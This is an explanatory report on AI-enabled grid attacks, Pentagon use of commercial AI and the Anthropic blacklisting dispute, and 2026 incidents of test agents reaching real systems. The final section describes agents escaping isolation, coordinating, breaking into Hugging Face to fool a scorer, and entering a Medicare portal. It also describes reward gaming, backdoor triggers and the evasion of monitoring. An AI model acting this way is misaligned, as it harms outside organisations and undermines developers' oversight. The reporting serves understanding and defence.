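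Lloyd's gets larger numbers partly because it counts disruption to supply chains, and partly because it assumes that the attackers damage generators, which take a long time to repair. It also assumes that the attack succeeds, which makes sense for an insurer estimating how much it might have to pay. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, a US policy institute, the attackers in this scenario needed to take down only 10% of the generators they targeted. GovAI's analysis concentrates on the earlier step of gaining control of enough sites at once.

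Lloyd's gave the attack a "benchmark return period" of 1 in 200, according to Fortune (2015). Taken literally, that means a 0.5% chance each year, or about 5% over a decade. Insurers commonly use 1-in-200-year events to test whether they could survive a very bad year, so the figure is probably better read as a planning standard than as a forecast. It also predates AI models that can hack. Lloyd's said the attack was technologically possible but not necessarily likely.

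Andrew Faulhaber, a visiting fellow at the Washington research institute CSIS, takes a more alarmed view of AI in *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack* (2026). He imagines power, banks, phones and flights all failing together in 2030. He calls this "unnervingly plausible" and suggests that terrorist groups or even individuals might be able to cause it. His main evidence is that Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of expert-level "capture-the-flag" tasks, in which a hacker breaks into a test system to find a hidden piece of text.

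This is good evidence that AI can find and exploit weaknesses, but the scenario requires much more than that. Faulhaber doesn't estimate how many systems the attackers would have to disable, how long the failures would last or what they would cost. He mainly argues for better coordination between government and industry, which would also help in a much smaller attack. His scenario is also closer to a worm attack than to either of GovAI's routes to a blackout, because shared software is probably the easiest way for one attacker to reach banks, phone companies and utilities at the same time.

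Analysts also disagree about whether the size of the US grid helps or hinders an attacker. CSIS's *Iran Conflict Heightens Cyber Threats to U.S. Energy Infrastructure* treats it as a weakness, because thousands of utilities have different budgets and security standards, and NERC estimates that the grid gains about 60 vulnerable points a day. GovAI treats the number of targets as an obstacle. Both can be right, since an attacker could easily get into some part of a large and varied grid but would struggle to get into all of it. CSIS adds that an attack in one region has cascading effects across the network, but failures don't always spread. The grid around Virginia absorbed its sudden losses of data-centre demand, and most of Europe kept its power during the blackout in Spain and Portugal.

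At the other extreme, *Lights Out* (Johansmeyer, 2025) compares past blackouts and concludes that a cyberattack that cuts power to tens of millions of people is "highly improbable". Previous blackouts caused by hackers have been less severe and easier to fix than people feared. This usefully corrects scenarios that assume the attacker succeeds at every step. But the record contains very few attacks, all limited by what human teams could do, so it is weak evidence about attackers with capable AI agents.

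The record of past attacks also reflects attackers' motives, as well as their abilities. GovAI thinks the most capable states may already be able to carry out an attack costing $100 billion, and that fear of retaliation or escalation holds them back outside active conflict. If so, AI might only slightly change the chance of such a blackout, which would depend heavily on the chance of a war between major powers. A terrorist group has less to fear from retaliation, but it would need AI to supply far more of the skill and organisation.

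### Why a $10 billion attack may be a better warning sign

AI companies often use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they commit to adding safeguards. GovAI advises against tying costly safeguards specifically to the $100 billion blackout. An AI system that enabled low-skilled attackers to cause such a blackout would probably pose more serious dangers in other fields, so a company that waited for this sign might already have missed signs of those dangers. AI's effect on the risk from the most capable states is unclear.

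GovAI suggests that $10 billion may be a more useful threshold, because attacks on that scale appear qualitatively easier. The person-day calculation shows one reason. At $143 per person per day, a $10 billion blackout would leave 100 million people without power for about 17 hours, or 10 million for a week. An attacker who triggered a big enough cascade could reach that total without the difficult task of sustaining the blackout, even if operators restored the grid at their normal speed.

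Attacks on grid batteries might also cause damage on this scale. Batteries International reports an estimate by the security company Centrii that hackers could destabilise the Texas grid by compromising about 1,500 battery units, or 5.4% of the total. The blackout could affect 30 million people and cost $12 billion to $65 billion. At GovAI's daily rate, those costs would mean 3 to 15 days without power for everyone affected, so even the low estimate implies a slow recovery. Centrii assesses cyber risk for energy companies, so it benefits when they worry about attacks.

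Centrii estimates that bringing the batteries up to a recognised security standard would cost $800 million to $2.8 billion. Assuming this prevented the attack completely, the expected savings for Texas as a whole would exceed the cost if the chance of an attack over the batteries' lifetime was above 1% on the most favourable figures, or above 23% on the least favourable.

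## Commercial AI in United States defence networks

GovAI thinks that fear of retaliation may keep the most capable states from attacking a rival's power grid in peacetime. Armed forces prepare for the war in which that restraint might fail. One reason they connect their equipment is to act before an opponent does, a reason that utilities mostly lack. The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, buys much of the AI it uses for this from commercial companies, so it depends on their software and sometimes on their judgement.

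### Deciding faster than an opponent

Suppose a drone films a mobile rocket launcher that will drive away in ten minutes. An analyst takes four minutes to spot it in the video. Staff take five more to pass the location to a headquarters and check that no friendly troops are nearby. A commander takes three minutes to decide and a gun crew takes two to fire. The total is 14 minutes, so the launcher escapes. If software flags the launcher within one minute and a shared map cuts the staff work to two, the total falls to eight minutes, and the commander still has three minutes to decide.

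These numbers are invented, but they show why officers want sensors, commanders and weapons on one network. The network saves time in finding and passing on information, while the decision itself takes as long as before. According to the U.S. Army's *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control*, the overall goal is "human decisions at machine speed". Brigadier General Michael Kaloostian, who directs the Army's work on future command and control, expects AI to help commanders make sense of a chaotic battlefield and to give them "decision overmatch".

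Pentagon policy in 2025 and 2026 also pushed for wider use of AI. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, set out six Critical Technology Areas, and officials cited by the University of Arizona said the shift would change how the military processes intelligence, manages supplies and deploys weapons. Three memoranda followed on 9 January 2026. *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes plans for an "AI-first" force, built around seven "Pace-Setting Projects" and orders to give AI developers wider access to military data. The Department of War's strategy memorandum (2026) commits the department to removing bureaucratic barriers to "deeper integration" of AI and describes those barriers as vestiges of older technology and older ways of fighting.

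"Speed wins; speed dominates," Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. He gave the Pentagon's AI office 30 days to define measures of how fast it deploys AI in the seven projects, with reports at least monthly after that. The strategy also includes what Courtney, in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, calls a 30-day model parity requirement, under which new commercial models should reach the forces within about a month of their public release.

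An army at war has a much stronger reason to adopt AI quickly than a utility, which loses some savings if it waits a year for a better product. The army might lose soldiers to an enemy that didn't wait. But measuring how quickly the Pentagon installs a model doesn't show whether the model improves anyone's decisions. Thirty days is also a short time to test software that will help choose targets, and some of the barriers the strategy would remove may be security checks.

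### What Maven and GenAI.mil do

The software company Palantir supplies the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which oversees the Pentagon's AI work, describes it as a tactical platform that combines sensor data and detects objects in real time. Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* puts the potential value of Palantir's Maven-related contracts at more than $1 billion.

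*Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a BBC report reprinted by MyJoyOnline, describes how people use Maven. Analysts call up satellite images and drone footage in the system, which then passes data to language models for tasks such as identifying possible military targets. Officials also often use Maven when writing one-page briefs for their superiors, and some US allies share intelligence through it.

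Maven handles classified work, and in 2024 Anthropic agreed to offer its Claude models through Palantir on a system the Pentagon had approved for data up to the "secret" level. The companies said human officials would keep their authority over decisions, according to SoylentNews' *Claude AI to process secret government data through new Palantir deal*.

GenAI.mil is closer to an office chatbot. It runs on an unclassified network and gives military and civilian staff access to several companies' models. It launched in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and added OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok in 2026. Officials use it to draft and check documents. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), one official says staff must run a product through AI at least once before bringing it to him.

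Another official told Vincent that at home, with a Claude subscription, he could do in 20 minutes what took him four hours on government systems. He complained that GenAI.mil couldn't read his inbox, connect to other software or let him build agents. In July, the Navy photographed a GenAI.mil team teaching sailors to build agents, so access may vary. These restrictions slow him down a lot, but they also limit the damage from mistakes, because a chatbot that can't reach his inbox can't leak it or send a wrong order from it.

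A mistake in Maven could do much more harm, even if a person approves every strike. If the software proposes 100 targets in an hour, one officer reviewing them all has 36 seconds for each. The three minutes that the commander had in the launcher example would disappear, because faster detection produces more decisions as well as quicker ones. A general who reads in a one-page brief that a building is a command post may not know whether an analyst or a language model drew that conclusion from the image.

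### One platform, open to every user

Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is the U.S. Army's attempt to put all the information a fighting unit needs into one system. On 18 July 2025, the Army announced a prototype contract with a team led by the weapons company Anduril, whose partners include Palantir (U.S. Army, *Army announces Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) prototype award*, 2025).

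Seven weeks later, on 5 September, the Army's own security review found "critical deficiencies in fundamental security controls, processes, and governance", according to Pomerleau's *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*. Gabriele Chiulli, the chief technology officer who had to authorise the prototype, wrote that the Army should treat it as "very high risk" because of the likelihood that an adversary would gain lasting, undetectable access. BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025) made Chiulli's memo widely known in October.

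According to *Army Memo Calls NGC2 Prototype 'Very High Risk'*, Particle.news' digest of press coverage, the memo's main findings were that any authorised user could see all the data, the system kept no record of what users did, and several third-party applications had serious flaws.

Letting every user see everything increases the chance that a thief will see any particular secret. Let p be the chance that someone steals a given user's login in a year, and n the number of users who can open a file. If thefts are independent,

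P(file exposed) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In a hypothetical force of ten units with 1,000 users each, every user's login has a 1-in-10,000 chance of being stolen in a year. A given file then has a 9.5% chance of exposure that year if only its own unit can open it, and a 63% chance if all 10,000 users can. Without activity records, the Army also couldn't tell which files the thief had opened, so it might have to assume that the enemy had read all of them.

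This is hard to avoid because the system exists to give soldiers information from outside their own unit. But a gun crew that needs a target's location doesn't need to know which spy or satellite found it. Access rules can share the location and withhold the source, though labelling the data takes work and a wrong label causes some delay.

The Army and the companies said the memo was out of date. Leo Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, said staff had resolved most of the problems within days or weeks, though one application still needed work, according to Particle.news. The Sunday Guardian reported that Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot" and that Palantir said "no vulnerabilities were found in the Palantir platform". Palantir's reply is consistent with the memo, because the memo's rating covered the whole prototype and the other companies' applications on it.

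A security review of a seven-week-old prototype can reasonably be expected to find gaps. However, soldiers were already using the prototype in live-fire exercises that September, and Anduril promoted their 26 artillery missions in an article cited by The Sunday Guardian. In June 2026 the Army announced that NGC2 was moving from prototyping to delivery, with Anduril leading work on a common data layer. The U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026) mentions validation exercises with two divisions. The public record doesn't include a second security review to compare with the first.

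### Why the Pentagon dropped Claude

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The two sides fell out that September while negotiating over Claude's use on GenAI.mil, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic wanted the contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

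Anthropic argued that Claude wasn't ready for safe use in either role, as a federal judge summarised in the *Anthropic vs. DoW preliminary injunction ruling* of March 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the military should make operational decisions, and said his exceptions covered only broad areas of use. The Pentagon argued that defence software must be available for any lawful mission. It held that elected officials and the law set the limits, and that software suppliers shouldn't add their own.

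On 27 February 2026, a day before the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Hegseth ordered the department to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk and gave the department six months to stop using Claude. Formal letters dated 3 March followed. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) says the government had never applied this label to an American company before. The label is meant for suppliers that could expose the military to spying or sabotage.

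The six months' notice was hard to reconcile with the label. Anthropic told the court that the Pentagon was requiring the company to keep supplying Claude while banning other contractors from using it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Analysts went on using Claude during a war, which is odd if it was dangerous enough to ban at once. The Pentagon could reply that removing Claude overnight would have been even more dangerous, which is probably true and shows how dependent the Pentagon had become on it.

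### Two courts, two answers

The government had used two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

| | Federal district court, California | Federal appeals court, Washington, DC |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the government, by 2 votes to 1 |
| Main reason | The government was punishing Anthropic for public criticism | Claude's restrictions could make it unreliable for military work |
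| Effect | Strikes down the broader restrictions | Lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and contracts |

In the California case, the government had told every federal agency, not just the Pentagon, to stop using Anthropic's products, and had banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the record of evidence for these measures "slim". Judge Rita Lin found no articulable basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

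The Washington judges considered a narrower question and gave less weight to motive. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the contract allowed. The majority accepted that the company might have "noble intentions" but held that the law concerns what a supplier does, not why, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

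The government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the government's version of Claude after installation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the judges found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could, in theory, send updates. The judges also cited occasions when Claude had refused tasks, although Anthropic had since resolved those problems.

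Much of this reasoning would apply to any commercial model. Google, OpenAI and xAI also train and update the models they sell, and their models can refuse requests too. Anthropic differed in that it had stated its limits openly and wouldn't remove them. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson centred her dissent on this point. In her view, the law doesn't treat "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk, as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

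Each side is partly right about reliability. Software that refuses a task in the middle of a battle has failed its operator, whatever the supplier's reasons. But a buyer can plan around a limit stated in the contract, for example by using a different model for that task, which isn't possible with a hidden flaw. Both sides also relied on the unpredictability of AI. Anthropic thought it made Claude unfit to fire weapons alone, while Judge Neomi Rao, who joined the majority, called the model "a fundamental black box" when the court heard the case in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. If she is right, a replacement from another company would be a black box as well.

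On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

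### Replacing a model inside Maven

Michael admitted in September that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model", and called this a mistake whatever the merits of the dispute. He worried that its only supplier might fall behind competitors. A supplier could also go bankrupt or suffer an attack like the ones on LiteLLM.

Palantir had built parts of Maven around Claude, which made it difficult to change models. Reuters reported in March that Maven used many prompts and workflows created with Anthropic's tools, and that Palantir would have to rebuild some of its software. Engineers refine prompts, the written instructions given to a model, by trial and error on the model they have.

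Suppose a workflow asks a model to list the vehicles in a drone report and sends the list to a map. If a new model replaces the old one and writes a sentence of explanation before the list, the map software may reject the whole answer, which engineers would notice quickly. It would be worse if the new model left out burnt-out trucks that the old one included, because the map would look normal but show a different set of vehicles. Someone has to test every workflow for these less visible changes, and the analysts have to learn how the new model behaves.

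Accounts differ on how long this took. On 10 September Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models and that Maven had moved "months ago". But several people familiar with the matter told the BBC that the Pentagon was still using Claude in late September, for intelligence work and in operations against Iran. They also described it as part of Maven. Michael is a named official who should know, and the anonymous sources included contractors who worked closely with the Pentagon. Perhaps Palantir had replaced Claude in the main system while some offices kept using Claude elsewhere.

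On 5 October the Pentagon said it had stopped using Anthropic's products, 220 days after Hegseth's order and more than five weeks after his deadline. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* also reports the statement. Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University, a former defence official, told the BBC that the delay shows such AI models "are not just plug and play".

The Pentagon now uses several suppliers, and Michael says that Maven's users prefer ChatGPT to Claude and find Grok faster than either. Having several suppliers should protect the Pentagon if one withdraws, provided that staff have already tested the important workflows on a second model. If rebuilding those workflows takes months, a contract with a spare supplier is of little use in the first week of a crisis. Kim and colleagues found that models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so using several suppliers gives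 less protection against wrong answers than their number suggests. Each new supplier also brings its own software, which the Pentagon has to check.

### Drones over civilian data centres

Military software also depends on data centres, many of which belong to cloud companies. On 1 March 2026, the day after the war with Iran began, drones directly struck two of Amazon's cloud data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a strike close to a third, in Bahrain, damaged it, according to Amazon. The strikes cut power and started fires, and water from the firefighting did more damage.

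Amazon's customers in the region had trouble with its basic computing, storage and database services. Businesses including banks, payment companies and the ride-hailing app Careem reported disruption. Public evidence doesn't establish that any military system depended on these buildings or failed because of the strikes, and Amazon runs separate facilities for classified US government work.

The way the data centres failed still matters for armed forces. Amazon divides each cloud region into "availability zones", groups of data centres far enough apart that one fire or flood shouldn't disable two of them. Customers who keep copies of their data in several zones can normally survive the loss of one. The strikes impaired two of the three zones in the Emirates region. The design relies on zones failing mostly independently, which is reasonable for accidents, but an attacker can hit several on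 the same day.

Defense Daily's *Hegseth Directs ‘AI-First’ Military Strategy* reports that the Pentagon may build data centres on military bases. This would keep its computing further from commercial sites, and the Pentagon could guard it better. But bases are obvious targets, and the data centres would still need a great deal of electricity. Some bases get their power from the small municipal utilities whose one-person IT departments worry the Department of Energy.

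### What separate networks protect against

The Pentagon runs separate networks for different levels of secrecy. NIPRNet carries unclassified information and connects to the internet. SIPRNet carries classified information and JWICS carries top-secret material. Both are air-gapped, meaning isolated from outside networks.

| Threat | Does isolation help? |
|---|---|
| A hacker on the internet looks for a way in | Yes, a great deal |
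| A supplier tries to change or switch off an installed model | Yes, if the model runs on the network's own computers |
| Someone inside the network misuses a valid login | No, this takes access rules and activity records |
| A model contains a hidden flaw before staff install it | No, and every network that installs it gets the same flaw |
| Staff need to repair a known flaw | It can make things worse, because they have to check the repair and carry it in |

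Suppose hackers have a 1% chance each year of breaking into each of three isolated networks, and the break-ins are independent. The chance that they break into all three in the same year is one in a million. If all three networks then install the same language model, which has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a serious hidden flaw, the chance of trouble on all three at once rises about a thousandfold, even though the networks are still isolated. These numbers are invented, but the shared model would account for most of the risk under almost any realistic ones.

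An attacker may not need a network connection to trigger such a flaw. If it is a backdoor of the kind Thapa and colleagues describe, the trigger could be a phrase in a captured document or a pattern painted on a vehicle, which would reach the model in the intelligence that analysts load every day. The air gap would stop the model from sending secrets directly out of the network, but the model could still misidentify a missile launcher as a bus and mislead an analyst.

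Fast updates add to the problem. If four suppliers each release a new model every three months and three networks install them all, staff have to approve 48 installations a year, each within about 30 days of release. They could save time by testing each model once and reusing the result on all three networks, but any flaw the test missed would then reach all three.

People can also connect AI to these networks without approval. In October 2026 the magazine WIRED reported that a contractor for the consulting company Accenture had connected a personal Claude Code agent to a system on NIPRNet that several intelligence agencies used. The agent reportedly had administrative access for about two months and appears to have sent passwords and a map of the network to an outside website. IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* summarises the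 allegations.

Accenture says that an independent investigation found the allegations to be without merit. It hasn't said who investigated or whether it denies that the contractor connected the agent. There is no evidence that anyone reached the classified networks. Jake Williams, a former NSA hacker, described a less direct danger, in which malicious code could behave normally on an unclassified system and then act differently once someone transferred it to a classified one without a proper review. Developers often write software on less secret networks and then move it to more secret ones, so the protection an air gap provides depends on that review.

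### Nuclear launch decisions

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a policy statement, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France joined it in a similar commitment that year. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

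These are political commitments, and other countries can't inspect an American or Chinese command system to check them. A later president could also change the policy. Congress went a little further in the defence act for the 2025 fiscal year, which states that the military's use of AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear decision.

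AI can be used in the steps leading up to a nuclear launch decision even if a person makes the decision itself. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which controls the country's nuclear forces, said in 2024 that AI could inform leaders faster but that a person must always decide. How much AI is used in early-warning or planning systems is mostly secret.

In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided the alarm was false. He doubted it partly because it showed only five missiles, when he expected a real attack to involve many more, and because ground radar didn't confirm it. A person in the same position today would need a source of information that doesn't pass through the same model as the warning. A promise to keep a human "in the loop" doesn't guarantee such a source, and a president might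 have only minutes to consult one.

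## AI agents that reached real systems during tests

The contractor accused of connecting an AI agent to a Pentagon network allegedly did so on purpose. In several other cases in 2026, agents accessed external computers that their developers hadn't meant them to reach. In the largest case, agents taking a hacking test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents acted independently, without an attacker directing them or OpenAI intending the break-in.

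### How the break-in unfolded

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. In each task, an agent must exploit a known flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI switched off some of its usual safeguards so the results would show the models' full ability. GPT-5.6 Sol took part, but most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never planned to release.

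According to a technical report OpenAI published on 26 August, agents in training started leaving each other notes in May, although they were supposed to work separately. An internal team noticed some of this activity later that month, along with unauthorised internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, which staff traced to ExploitGym. They advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service, which OpenAI rebuilt before restarting its hacking tests on 7 July.

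The isolation around the tests then failed again, and the agents reached the public internet.

| Date in July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 | Agents reach the internet and set up a new message board |
| 10 | An agent finds 14 working Hugging Face logins that users had exposed online, and shares them |
| 11 | Agents run commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| 12 | Agents gain administrator-level access to several groups of servers |
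| 13 | Hugging Face cuts them off |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 | An alert at OpenAI starts an investigation |
| 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |

The agents needed less than 13 hours to get from a single server to administrator-level access. They ran code on 41 servers, took passwords and keys for Hugging Face's internal systems, and copied four private code repositories and some private data. OpenAI (2026) reported in updates to its first disclosure that they also used four accounts on four other online services.

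### What the agents were after

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' records, two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents. Roughly 1,200 used the message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

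Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the automatic scorer would also check how they got each flag. Wijk and colleagues find that the agents seemed to have carried out the attack mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it, and less to steal answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts more emphasis on agents looking up solutions online, but also describes their attempts to satisfy the scorer.

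OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent got its flag. The agents could have submitted the flags they already had, so breaking into Hugging Face did not raise their scores.

Impossible tasks were a large part of the problem. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of them probably can't be solved. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so each was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a task that a model had solved. An agent with a solvable task had much less reason to look for a way around it.

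Some agents wrote that the attack was unethical and refused to take part. Another paused because it had no permission to attack a real company, then carried on when a different agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. More than 90% of the 533 agents already using the board quickly joined in.

The number of agents made this much more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that only one agent in 10,000 would start a message board. A trial with ten agents would have a 0.1% chance of revealing the problem, but with 20,000 agents there would be an 86% chance that at least one started a board. One board was enough because the other agents had much the same training and tended to respond to it in the same way. Their shared training was a common cause, like the one that made Virginia's data centres disconnect together.

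Wijk and colleagues had only six days at OpenAI's offices and relied on AI to read most of the roughly 1,300 agent transcripts. They agreed the scope with OpenAI, which could remove non-public information from their report. They say the removals left out nothing important to their conclusions except where the report notes it.

### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face discovered the attack with a system that uses language models to sort security alerts. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says its staff then tried to use AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions. The safeguards against hacking in the commercial models they tried first blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, on their own computers and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days.

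OpenAI learned of its own role only well after Hugging Face had contained the attack, according to people familiar with the investigation cited in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. The dates OpenAI gave are consistent with this. Its alert on 19 July came six days after Hugging Face had cut the agents off, and concerned different activity, inside OpenAI's own network. Investigators connected that activity to the attack when they found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files.

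Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focuses on earlier warning signs that OpenAI failed to act on. The decision on 27 June was probably the best chance to prevent the attack, because staff had already seen agents misusing the network and knew which test the agents came from. OpenAI says the leaders handling the July outage didn't know about the message board, even though another team had seen it in May.

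### A Medicare portal and three other organisations

The other well-documented cases differ in what the agents were doing and in how long the affected organisations waited to hear about it.

| System | Connection | Outside party affected | Time before the developer told them |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI research model and GPT-5.6 Sol | Software downloads only, until isolation failed | Hugging Face | 9 days after the first commands on its servers |
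| Unreleased OpenAI model | Reached the web during a research task | Operator of Australia's Medicare | 84 days |
| Three Claude models | Internet access that Anthropic thought was off | Three organisations | Up to about four months |

In the Medicare case, OpenAI had asked an agent to research public spending on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria, according to Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano*. The agent had trouble finding the figures, so it entered a non-public part of a statistics portal, where it ran commands, read internal files and credentials, and saved files of its own. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent saw any patient's records.

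The breach happened on 18 June. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI discovered it in August and emailed the government on 10 September, using a publicly listed address. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand the facts first. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without that email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. OpenAI has now notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

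Anthropic looked for similar cases after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found six in which Claude had broken into real systems. The earliest was from April. Claude's instructions said that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company running the tests.

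The three models behaved differently when they saw signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was inside a real company's systems and continued, reaching a database with several hundred rows of real data. Claude Mythos 5 considered that its target might be real, wrongly decided that it was still in a simulation and published a malicious package on PyPI, the index that also distributed the altered versions of LiteLLM. The package ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. An unreleased research model broke into its target but stopped once it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic sees a hopeful pattern in this, but rightly warns against drawing conclusions from three uncontrolled cases.

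Anthropic argues that its incidents were mostly operational failures, since Claude didn't try to escape and had false information about where it was. This fairly distinguishes them from OpenAI's case, but it made little difference to the organisations that Claude attacked. The two that Anthropic made contact with before publishing hadn't noticed the intrusions.

Irregular was also involved in cases at Google and Meta. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI described its incidents involving Irregular and the UK's AISI as separate from the Hugging Face attack. Developers that share an evaluator all depend on it, much as they would on a shared software supplier. One wrong setting in its test environment could give competing companies' models the same unintended route to the internet. However, a fix for one customer can also protect the rest.

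AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%). Anthropic's six break-ins amount to about one per 23,500 runs. The rates aren't comparable, because an unsanctioned action isn't necessarily a break-in at a real organisation.

Companies don't always disclose these incidents voluntarily. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI did not confirm that its agents had targeted a German wiki until after Reuters had reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone and argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents. At the Australian inquiry, Kwon said that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting.

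### Why developers connect agents at all

Cutting every connection would prevent most of these incidents, but it would also make many agents useless. An agent that researches health spending has to read websites, and one that writes software usually needs to download other people's code. OpenAI's test environment allowed downloads through an internal service so that agents wouldn't have to contact public sites directly.

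Tests also need to resemble the real world, or their results will be poor evidence of what a model could do outside the test. Anthropic thinks developers should weigh the realism that internet access provides against the risks. Realistic details can cause problems even in a simulation. In one of Anthropic's cases, the invented target company happened to share its name with a real website, which Claude then attacked.

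Disconnecting an agent from the internet can also lead it to seek a way around the block if its task still requires access. In May, OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet exercise that depended on several online files, but blocked its internet access. The agent couldn't do the exercise as intended, so it tried to get around the block and failed. Its attempt followed the same pattern as the ExploitGym attack. Developers therefore need to check that a task is possible with the access they allow, and reward an agent for reporting that it isn't.

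### Pauses and new safeguards

OpenAI stopped all use of the research model on 25 July. It also paused for two weeks some training of the models it planned to release, and delayed its largest planned training run. That run restarted on 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra*.

When models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or tests, OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of their written reasoning. After the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can confirm a false alarm within 30 minutes. On 27 June, staff instead let the test continue after seeing a real problem. A pause within 30 minutes would also have been fast enough in July, when the agents took most of a day to spread through Hugging Face's servers.

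OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. But it improved the monitors using lessons from this incident, so they may do less well on a different one. In early experiments, the instructions and controls in its public products made agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. These controls can also hide a model's full ability, so OpenAI will still need strong isolation for tests that leave them off.

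Despite the new measures, an agent in training got past OpenAI's internet restrictions on 20 September, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI stopped that training run and then paused all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

Detection and disclosure seem to have become faster. In October Kwon said OpenAI was monitoring models in real time during tests and had told the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. OpenAI is also spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of old records for incidents it missed.

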